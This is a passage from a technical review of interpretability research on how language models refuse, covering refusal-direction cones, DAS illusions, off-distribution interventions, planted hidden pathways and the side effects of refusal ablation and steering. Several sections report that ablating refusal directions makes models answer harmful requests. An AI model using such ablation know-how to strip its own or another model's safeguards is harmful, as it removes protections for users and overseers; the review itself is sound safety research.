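| (1, 0) | 4, answers | 5.7, refuses |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2, answers | 7.9, refuses |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2, answers | 7.9, refuses |
| (0, 1) | 4, answers | 5.7, refuses |

Every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes both tests, and ablating any of them leaves harmless requests unchanged. These directions form a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, but the model's decision depends only on the coordinate along (0.71, 0.71).

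An experiment by Wollschläger and colleagues suggests that real cones contain more than a single quantity. For each prompt, they took the best result from several directions in Gemma-2-2B's four-dimensional cone and compared it with the best of an equal number of randomly varied responses under a single trained direction. With few samples, the several directions ended refusal more often, though with many samples random variation mattered more. If refusal depended only on a + b, ablating (0.71, 0.71) would set that sum to zero on every prompt, and trying other directions would not help. However, the several directions could still have done better under a single quantity if training had missed the best direction.

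### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Ablating a direction v from an activation x doesn't change the coordinate along a perpendicular direction r at that point in the model, because r·v = 0 and so r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x. But the ablation can still change the coordinate along r in later layers. Suppose x has a coordinate of 4 along v and 2 along r, and a later neuron adds half of the first coordinate to the second. The coordinate along r normally ends up at 4, but with v ablated it stays at 2.

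Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other's presence in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions r and v meet if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, r) = cos(x₋ᵥ, r) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵣ, v)

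Here x is the ordinary activity, and x₋ᵥ and x₋ᵣ are the activity at the same layer after ablating v or r there and at earlier layers. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the activity expresses the other. Training only approximates this, by penalising changes in the cosines at the last token of harmful requests.

With this penalty, Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each ended more refusals than random directions did, but those found later were less effective. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating them together worked better with each direction added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms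 control refusal.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In a model with thousands of other dimensions, signals like a and b could meet the definition, since removing one leaves the other unchanged. Removing both would also have a larger effect than removing either alone. Both results are possible even though the model adds the two signals into one sum and makes a single decision from it.

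In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) examined how steering vectors act through later components of the model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors, all applied at the same layer. The vectors were far from parallel, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. For each vector, they identified the roughly 10% of connections between later components that carried most of its effect. When they restricted each vector to the connections found for another, it kept most of its effect on the next-token logits. Random sets of connections twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

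Quite different directions can therefore act through mostly the same later components. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the representationally independent directions, which might behave differently.

Even if "a single direction" mediates refusal, in the sense that removing it is enough to stop the model refusing, a whole cone of other directions may work too. We can't infer how many quantities the model itself uses from the number of directions that work.

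### An inert part and a dormant part

Researchers can also train a direction for activation patching. In distributed alignment search, or DAS, they copy only the coordinate along a direction d from a source run into a base run:

x′ = x_base + d(d·(x_source − x_base))

They adjust d until the patched model gives the answer that belongs to the source prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how this can mislead. The network turns a number x into three hidden values and then into an output y:

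h = (x, 0, x)  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first value, h₁, is inert. It varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is dormant, because it is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. Only h₃ transmits information from the input to the output.

A source run with x = 5 has the hidden state (5, 0, 5), and a base run with x = 1 has (1, 0, 1). Copying h₃ from the source run into the base run changes the output from 1 to 5, while copying h₁ or h₂ alone does not change it. The direction d = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the inert h₁ with the dormant h₂. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along d is (2, 2, 0). Adding that part to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

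This direction has the same effect on the output as h₃. But its signal comes from h₁, which does not affect the output, and acts through h₂, which the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2-small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained one direction in the hidden activity of a neuron block and another in the residual stream. The block's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the block's activity have no effect on the stream. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's logit lead that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

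| What they copied | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neuron block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that answer's lead. Removing the direction's inert part eliminated most of this effect, so Makelov and colleagues call the direction an interpretability illusion. They consider the residual-stream direction genuine because further experiments linked it to the known mechanism for this task.

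### What remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that good directions also fail the test for an illusion, which is to remove the inert part of a direction, the part that doesn't affect the output, and check whether the effect survives. In the tiny network, the output depends only on the coordinate along (0, 2, 1). The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and an inert remainder. Copying along only (0, 0.4, 0.2) changes the output from 1 to 1.8, a change 20% as large as the original effect.

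This figure depends on the vector's length. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length less than 1, which shrinks the patch. The table gives the output for both directions, with and without rescaling to length 1.

| Direction | Whole direction | Inert part removed | Inert part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ joined | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make h₃ look worse, but it restores the full effect. The objection still succeeds for this network because, with or without rescaling, the test doesn't single out the misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions. They say such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix separate components.

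Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The direction in the neuron block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. They note that the logit measure can reach about 50% when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

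The two sides now agree more about training data. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and the reply objects that such a direction will overfit. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

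The remaining question is partly one of interpretation. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure" in the model. That label makes little difference to the claim that a component implements refusal, because a dormant route does not affect the output in ordinary runs. It is not yet known how often trained directions act through such routes in the residual stream, where most refusal directions lie, though Makelov and colleagues think the risk is lower there.

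### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2-small, the trained direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the change in score per unit change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning that curvature is ignored, adding a vector v to the state changes the score by w·v. Copying the whole state adds Δ, and copying along a direction d of length one adds d(d·Δ). The effects are therefore

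whole = w·Δ  part(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁ to d_n. The pieces dᵢ(dᵢ·Δ) add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

Σ part(dᵢ) = w·Σ dᵢ(dᵢ·Δ) = w·Δ

A part can exceed the whole only if the other parts together push the score the other way.

Suppose the state changes by Δ = (1, 1) and the gradient is w = (3, −2). Copying the whole state changes the score by 3 − 2 = 1. Copying only the first coordinate changes it by 3, and copying only the second changes it by −2. Copying the first coordinate alone has three times the effect of copying the whole state because it leaves out the change in the second coordinate, which partly offsets the first in the source run.

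The larger effect doesn't mean that the first coordinate isolates the concept better. If the concept is exactly what differs between the two runs, its direction is (0.71, 0.71), and copying along that has an effect of 1. Training for the largest effect would lead away from it, to a direction midway between those of Δ and w, where the effect is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) = ½(1 + √26) ≈ 3.05

### What the training objective rewards

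Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in fourteen base models, on tasks such as subject–verb agreement and sentiment. They first patched the last state before the output. Copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt, which gives a known value for comparison. They trained with several objectives, each starting from the same random directions.

| Objective | What it rewards | Effect relative to the whole state |
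|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Making the source answer as probable as possible | Medians of 1.64 to 3.00 across models |
| Distribution matching | Reproducing the source run's next-token probabilities | Medians of 0.91 to 1.06 across models |
| Squared error | Reproducing the effect of the whole state | Median distance of 3% from 1 |

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a direction's effect grows, even after that effect matches the whole state's. Directions found by minimising this loss had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction measurably could. Even on new prompts, the test prompts of one dataset, this happened in 223 of 224 such cases.

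Tanyel and Ayvaz then compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 places inside the six smallest models. Patching the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

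Much of the excess came from changes in attention, since holding attention at its values from the base run removed 58% of the total. The choice of target also mattered. Directions optimised with squared error to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt still overshot at most places, but those optimised to match the effect of copying the whole state at the same place came close to that value.

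An untrained difference in means also stayed close to the whole state, except on one task that Tanyel and Ayvaz left out of the comparison. The warning therefore applies mainly to directions trained for their effect, and less to the usual kind of refusal direction.

### Whole-state patching as a reference for refusal

The same comparison would suit learned refusal directions. Researchers would copy the whole state at one layer and position from a harmless run into a matched harmful one and record the fall in a refusal score. They would then copy only the coordinate along the learned direction. If copying the whole state lowers the score by 4 and copying only the coordinate lowers it by 10, the extra 6 is not further evidence that the model's refusal signal lies along that direction. If copying the whole state has no effect, the direction's effect is poor evidence that refusal normally passes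 through that layer and position. A state may matter only in combination with another, as with the AND gate earlier, so copying both together is also worthwhile.

Counting refusals is not enough here. If copying the whole state already ends every refusal, the count cannot fall any further, even if the direction has a larger effect.

No published study appears to make this comparison for a learned refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* copies whole residual states between harmful and harmless prompts one layer at a time, which would supply the reference value. Reblitz-Richardson's patching in OLMo-3 came closer, but it used directions from recordings and did not measure refusal.

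Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only copying between runs in base models, and they caution that their numbers don't carry over to ablation or steering. Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions with cross-entropy, the objective that produced the excess, but applied it to ablation and addition. It is therefore unknown whether their directions exceed what the model itself does.

The reference state also needs a control. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), replacing a whole state with either an average harmful state or an average harmless one restored refusal. As a control, one could copy states between two harmless requests, as with "cake" and "kite" earlier, and between two harmful requests, both of which should still be refused.

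A direction could also pass the comparison and still be misleading. In the tiny network, copying along the direction that joins h₁ and h₂ changes the output by 4, as much as copying the whole state does.

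## States the model never produces on its own

In the tiny network, copying along the misleading direction gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1). No input produces that state, because h₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs. Activity that a model does not produce on ordinary inputs is off-distribution.

Every intervention described so far rests on the assumption that the altered state is one the model could be in, or is close enough to one that later layers handle it in the usual way. If this assumption is wrong, a change in refusal may show how the model reacts to abnormal activity rather than how it normally refuses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that researchers often don't test this assumption, even when they multiply a feature's activity by as much as 15.

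### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, and its ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. An intervention that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) creates (1, 1), which lies √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and is therefore outside the circle, even though each number occurs in ordinary states. Grant and colleagues prove that some swap of this kind must leave the region of ordinary states unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

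Grant and colleagues also measured three kinds of intervention on real language models: adding a difference in means, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and copying activity along a learned subspace. For each, they calculated the average distance the altered states would have to move to match a set of natural ones. In all three cases, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. None of the tests involved refusal, and they say the result does not make the methods invalid.

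Steering a model's internal state in a straight line can also move it outside the normal region if ordinary states lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's own states gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line.

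Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, a state produced by steering almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces. Roughly, this is because the possible prompts can be listed, while steering can reach a continuum of states. But the theorem applies equally to steering too weak to change a single word of output, so it can't be used to distinguish a damaging intervention from a trivial one.

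Their experiment is more informative about refusal. In three small chat models, they subtracted a refusal vector on ten harmful prompts, then searched the vocabulary at each position for the token whose ordinary activity came closest to the altered activity. They found no match, even at the first token, and the closest token was usually the one already in the prompt. The altered state therefore resembled the original request's state with an unusual shift added, rather than the state of a harmless request. The search kept the prompt's length fixed, so it provides little evidence about longer prompts.

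### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An off-distribution state is harmless if what is unusual about it has no effect on later layers. Suppose the next layer depends on a state h only through Wh, where W is a weight matrix, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, and the layer's output is unchanged. A change can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate and the intervention moves it from 3 to 7.

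Later layers seem to absorb many small changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports regions in which small changes barely affect the output, and the output changes abruptly at the boundaries between them. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the residual stream and found that the difference along that vector shrank over the following layers. A random change may therefore have no effect, which is another reason why beating a random control is weak evidence.

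Replacing a model's internal state with different states equally far from the original can have different effects on its predictions. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Gurnee found that replacing a state with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually damaging compared with more realistic baselines.

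Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but influences the output after an intervention. They give an example with two classes, which we can read as refused and answered requests. A state of four numbers feeds three units, and each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5  u₂ = h₂ − 0.5  u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

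The network refuses if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Here the difference in means between refused and answered requests is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Refused request 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answered request 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered request 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
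| Answered request 1 plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answered request 2 plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference makes the model refuse both requests. The first refusal comes entirely from u₃, which is never active on a natural request of either kind. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both refusals as evidence for the same mechanism.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting an altered state onto mixtures of natural refused states and checking whether the effect survives. Here it does not, which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. But both altered states project onto the average of the two refused requests, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which also has a total of zero. The network would not refuse this average, although it refuses both requests. An average of ordinary states can itself be unusual, which matters for any ablation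 that uses an average as the replacement value.

An intervention may also cause a change that has no effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class and a signal from the context. The signal normally needs a strength of at least 1 to make the network choose the third class, but after the intervention, a little more than 0.75 is enough. At lower strengths, the intervention seems to work as intended. In a chat model, a refusal intervention that seemed to work on single requests could similarly have unintended effects in a long conversation or with a different system prompt.

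Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. It doesn't matter that the refusal came through u₃ if the claim is only that adding a direction can make a model refuse, but it does matter if the claim is that the model normally refuses this way.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

In an unmodified model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value any test prompt reached. The pathways therefore stayed inactive on those prompts and did not change the models' decisions, but an intervention could still activate them.

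Some pathways were new units, and others drove either one existing neuron or 64. The hardest kind to detect spread its signal over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

The two tasks were subject–verb agreement, in which a model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen altered the residual stream by copying whole states, adding differences in means at up to five times their natural size, and copying along learned directions. Across all their experiments, they ran 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions. They labeled each intervention by rerunning it with the planted pathways switched off. If the intervention had produced the intended answer but the answer flipped without the pathways, it had succeeded through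 the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen then tested whether distance from ordinary activity could identify these wrong-mechanism successes. The simplest measure, the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural one, had an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, which is worse than guessing. Wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activity than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, normal-looking change, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

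The measure did better, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.84, when they included failed interventions and asked whether a planted pathway had supplied most of the decision. It can help detect disruption in general. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from interventions that succeed, and for those the measure was useless or misleading.

### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the altered site. It has four steps:

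1. Run the model on ordinary prompts. For each answer, record the range of each later neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Perform the intervention and note the model's answer and its lead L, the difference between the logits of the two possible answers.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron into its recorded range for that answer. Work forward layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected activity.
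4. Measure how much of the lead disappears, relative to the typical lead m in ordinary runs.

If L_c is the lead after clamping, the score is

C = max(0, sign(L) × (L − L_c)) / m

For example, if an intervention gives a lead of 6, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical lead is 4, then C = (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. The part of the lead that depended on neurons outside their normal ranges was larger than a typical lead. If the unusual part of a state doesn't affect later layers, clamping doesn't change the lead and C is zero.

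The table compares this test with three distance-based checks. The first two use only the altered state. Mahalanobis distance scales distance by how much natural activity varies in each direction. The transplant check, from Grant and colleagues, takes the part of the altered state that nearby natural states can't account for, adds it to ordinary prompts, and records the largest change in output. Each entry gives the range of average AUCs across models and tasks, for successful interventions only.

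| Check | Pathways that push neurons out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Transplant check | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping was the most reliable check for pathways that push neurons out of range, but it had an advantage. A new unit that is inactive on every ordinary prompt has a natural range of zero, so clamping holds it at zero. This is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success, and they treat this case as a sanity check.

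Pathways that stay in range are the fairer test, and on these clamping had an AUC of only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. The last row shows a variant that first replaces each later layer's activity with the closest match built from 30 similar natural states, so that it can detect unusual combinations. This raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the pronoun task, however, the AUC was 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, and no check was reliable in every case.

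Individual results from these experiments are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the clamping test's AUC from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Training finds the pathways

Liu and Chen also trained directions on the models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of these directions' successes depended mostly on the pathways, not counting the kind that stays in range. On the agreement task, the share was below 8% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Optimisation evidently uses a hidden pathway when that is easier than the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues had already reported a similar effect in GPT-2-small. Planting the pathways let Liu and Chen measure the effect in four models, but it doesn't show how often such pathways arise naturally.

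Liu and Chen also tested directions trained on the unmodified models. They applied these directions at up to four times their normal strength and left in place the pathways that push neurons out of range. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the pronoun successes relied mostly on those pathways. A direction that comes from the model's ordinary workings can therefore still act through an abnormal route when amplified.

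One remedy is to penalise abnormal activity during training. In GPT-2, penalising it in later layers reduced the share of pronoun-task successes that depended on the pathway from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues had earlier penalised distance at the altered site itself, which reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy. They warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

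### How often this happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen looked for natural cases by applying the clamping test to the same models without any planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if C was above 1. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any standard intervention, and at most 0.2% for differences in means, including those at several times natural strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard interventions produced no suspicious successes in these averages.

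Restricted training did produce some suspicious successes in Qwen. Liu and Chen barred the trained direction from the main axes of natural variation and from the best direction found without restrictions, so any success had to come from elsewhere. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes were suspicious with one axis excluded and 47 of 155 with four, or about 30% in each case. On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the method's 2,232 successes with one axis excluded was suspicious, so restricted training does not always have this effect.

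In the suspicious Qwen cases, the intervention pushed neurons that are active in ordinary runs beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no way to confirm the mechanism without planted pathways. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence if later layers respond to the clamping itself, as in self-repair.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about individual neurons. At the same threshold, the test detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when the pathway kept them in range. If natural models contain many hidden pathways that keep neurons in range, this experiment would have missed nearly all of them.

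### Which refusal interventions are most exposed

None of these rates carries over directly to refusal, because the tasks tested grammar and pronouns, where a single word determines the answer. Liu and Chen ran a small test on a chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in which 1 of 599 successes was suspicious, but they used plain text rather than the chat format.

There is some direct evidence that unusual states distort refusal experiments, including by hiding an effect. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) removed a set of directions associated with harmful requests at one layer. Without any replacement, Gemma-2-2B gave harmful answers to none of 32 requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 34%. Substituting the average values from harmless requests raised the rates to 88% for Gemma and 91% for Llama. Someone who had tried only the first version on Gemma might have concluded that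 these directions don't influence refusal. However, the score counts harmful answers, so the zero could include incoherent responses as well as refusals.

The table gives the likely results of four checks on common refusal interventions. No published study appears to have run all four on refusal, so the entries are inferences from the experiments described so far.

| Intervention | Length of the state | Distance from natural states | Clamping later neurons | Coherent output |
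|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a whole state from a matched prompt | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Usually passes |
| Removing a direction by projection | Usually passes | Varies | Untested | Usually passes, but failed in RWKV |
| Adding the natural difference in means | Usually passes | Varies | Probably passes | Usually passes |
| Adding several times that difference | Often fails | Usually fails | Varies | Often fails |
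| Setting many neurons or features to typical levels | Usually passes | Can pass | Can miss unusual combinations | Usually passes |
| Using a direction trained for its effect | Can pass | Can pass | Can miss unusual combinations | Can pass |

Strong amplification is the most likely to push activations outside their normal range, but the problem is often visible. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that steering vectors often need to be at least as large as the activations they alter. A vector's strength is hard to interpret without comparing it to the size of those activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the strengths that worked differed by an order of magnitude between models, partly because the models' activations differ in size.

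Trained directions are more worrying because they can pass every check in the table. Sets of features can also put the model in a state it never produces on its own. Khindkar and Povarova raised 250 features to their average levels on harmful requests. Each level was typical, but as in the circle example, that didn't guarantee that the model would ever produce all 250 together on a question about learning Spanish.

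Checking that a state has a normal length is the easiest test to run and the least informative. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates each state towards a new direction while keeping its length fixed, which separates the effects of direction and length. But a state of normal length can still point in a direction the model never normally produces.

Distances are useful if researchers compare them with natural variation. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, reports that its intervention moved states by 1.5% to 3.6% of their length at an early layer and 5.3% to 14.3% at a late one. The shift was 0.06 to 0.13 times the natural spread between prompts at the early layer and at most 0.60 times at the late one. These figures are much more informative than a strength setting, though Liu and Chen's results show that even a small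 shift can act through the wrong pathway.

Fixed thresholds are less helpful. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, flags any patched state with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. As the formula is written, ordinary activity that varies in 200 dimensions would typically score about 14, so the threshold would flag almost all of it.

A high cosine similarity can also mislead. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered states had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and describes this as well within the natural range. But 95% of natural pairs had a cosine of at least 0.997, so a state at 0.991 would pass the 0.99 threshold and still be unusual. The paper's other control is stronger, because interventions at a neighbouring token moved the state about as far but had much less effect on the model's stated confidence. General disturbance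 therefore can't explain the result.

The clamping test could be adapted to refusals induced by an intervention. Researchers would record each later neuron's activation range on requests that the model refuses by itself, then clamp the neurons to those ranges while adding the refusal direction to harmless requests. If the refusals vanished, they depended on activity outside those ranges. Refusal prompts vary much more than Liu and Chen's templates, so the ranges would be wide and the test less sensitive. The test would also need to cover attention heads and more than one token, since the original clamps only neurons at the final position.

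Ablation is harder to test this way. When an ablated model answers a harmful request, the natural comparison is with other harmful requests that it answers without intervention, but a well-trained model may answer very few. Ranges from harmless requests would be a poor substitute, because the activations of neurons that respond to a dangerous topic might fall outside them for reasons unrelated to the ablation. Clamping those neurons could then make a genuine effect look abnormal.

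Cheng and colleagues traced refusal vectors through later components and found that freezing all attention patterns at their unsteered values weakened the effect of steering by only 8.8% on average. In ordinary runs, however, Chu and colleagues found heads that attend to the harmful word and influence the heads that write refusal. The added vector may directly supply what attention would otherwise have to gather, and so skip part of the normal route to refusal. How far steered and natural refusals share a route is still unknown, because Cheng and colleagues compared steered runs with unsteered ones and not with natural refusals.

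## Specificity: what else the component does

Even an intervention that acts through a model's ordinary workings can affect more than refusal. Removing or amplifying a component changes everything the component does, so a change in refusals may be a by-product of another change.

### Several functions in one component

A component is polysemantic if it takes part in several unrelated functions. A neuron might respond to weapons, court documents and cooking instructions, and setting it to zero would then affect how the model handles all three.

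The usual explanation is superposition. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-IT has 3,584 dimensions, so at most 3,584 directions can all be perpendicular to each other. A language model probably has to represent far more features of text than that, and it can do so by storing them as overlapping directions. The overlaps cause interference, which stays manageable as long as few features are active at once.

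Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions: refusal as (1, 0), medicine as (−0.5, 0.87) and law as (−0.5, −0.87). A question about medical law activates the medicine and law features, which add up to (−1, 0). Projecting out the refusal direction leaves (0, 0), the same state as for a question about neither topic, so the ablation erases medical law along with refusal.

In a real model most overlaps are much smaller, and their effect depends on the intervention. If later layers read another feature as the coordinate along a direction f, that coordinate becomes

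after removal: f·x − (f·r)(r·x)  after addition: f·x + α(f·r)

If the overlap f·r is 0.1 and a harmless prompt has a coordinate of 2 along r, removing r changes the other feature by only 0.2, while adding r with strength α = 20 changes it by 2. The side effect of removal is limited by the prompt's existing coordinate along r, but the side effect of addition grows with α.

### Refusals lost for other reasons

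Damaging a model's ability to recognize harm can stop it from refusing, because it no longer treats the request as harmful. A test for this damage must check whether the model can use its knowledge of harm, not just whether it retains it. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in three models and then trained new probes for moral content, which were still perfectly accurate in all three. But Llama-3.1-8B had become worse at moral judgements, which the probes alone would not have shown.

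Damage to instruction following can also lower a refusal count. Models learn to refuse and to behave as an assistant in overlapping stages of training, and a component may support both. If a model rambles or continues the user's text instead of replying, it has not complied, but a phrase list will record a lost refusal. Testing the model on harmless instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, would reveal this damage.

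A component may also control tone. If it produces apologetic or formal language, removing it should change a harmless letter of apology as well as a refusal.

### The cost to general abilities

Before and after removing the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues tested their models on four standard tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

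| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the first three tests showed no consistent loss, but TruthfulQA scores fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The drop suggests that the direction also affects how models answer questions on sensitive topics. The tests did not use the chat format, so they provide little evidence about whether the ablated models were still good assistants.

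Amplification has had much larger side effects. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the features active while it refused one harmful request, then tested which ones raised refusal on 250 other prompts. They held the best one at a fixed high level, 10 or 12, and compared this with adding a system prompt about safety and with forcing some attention heads to attend more to that prompt. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts.

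| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher level, the model lost more than half its accuracy in mathematics, and its MMLU score approached the 25% expected from guessing. It did not refuse any of the test questions, so the losses came from wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general abilities than people had thought.

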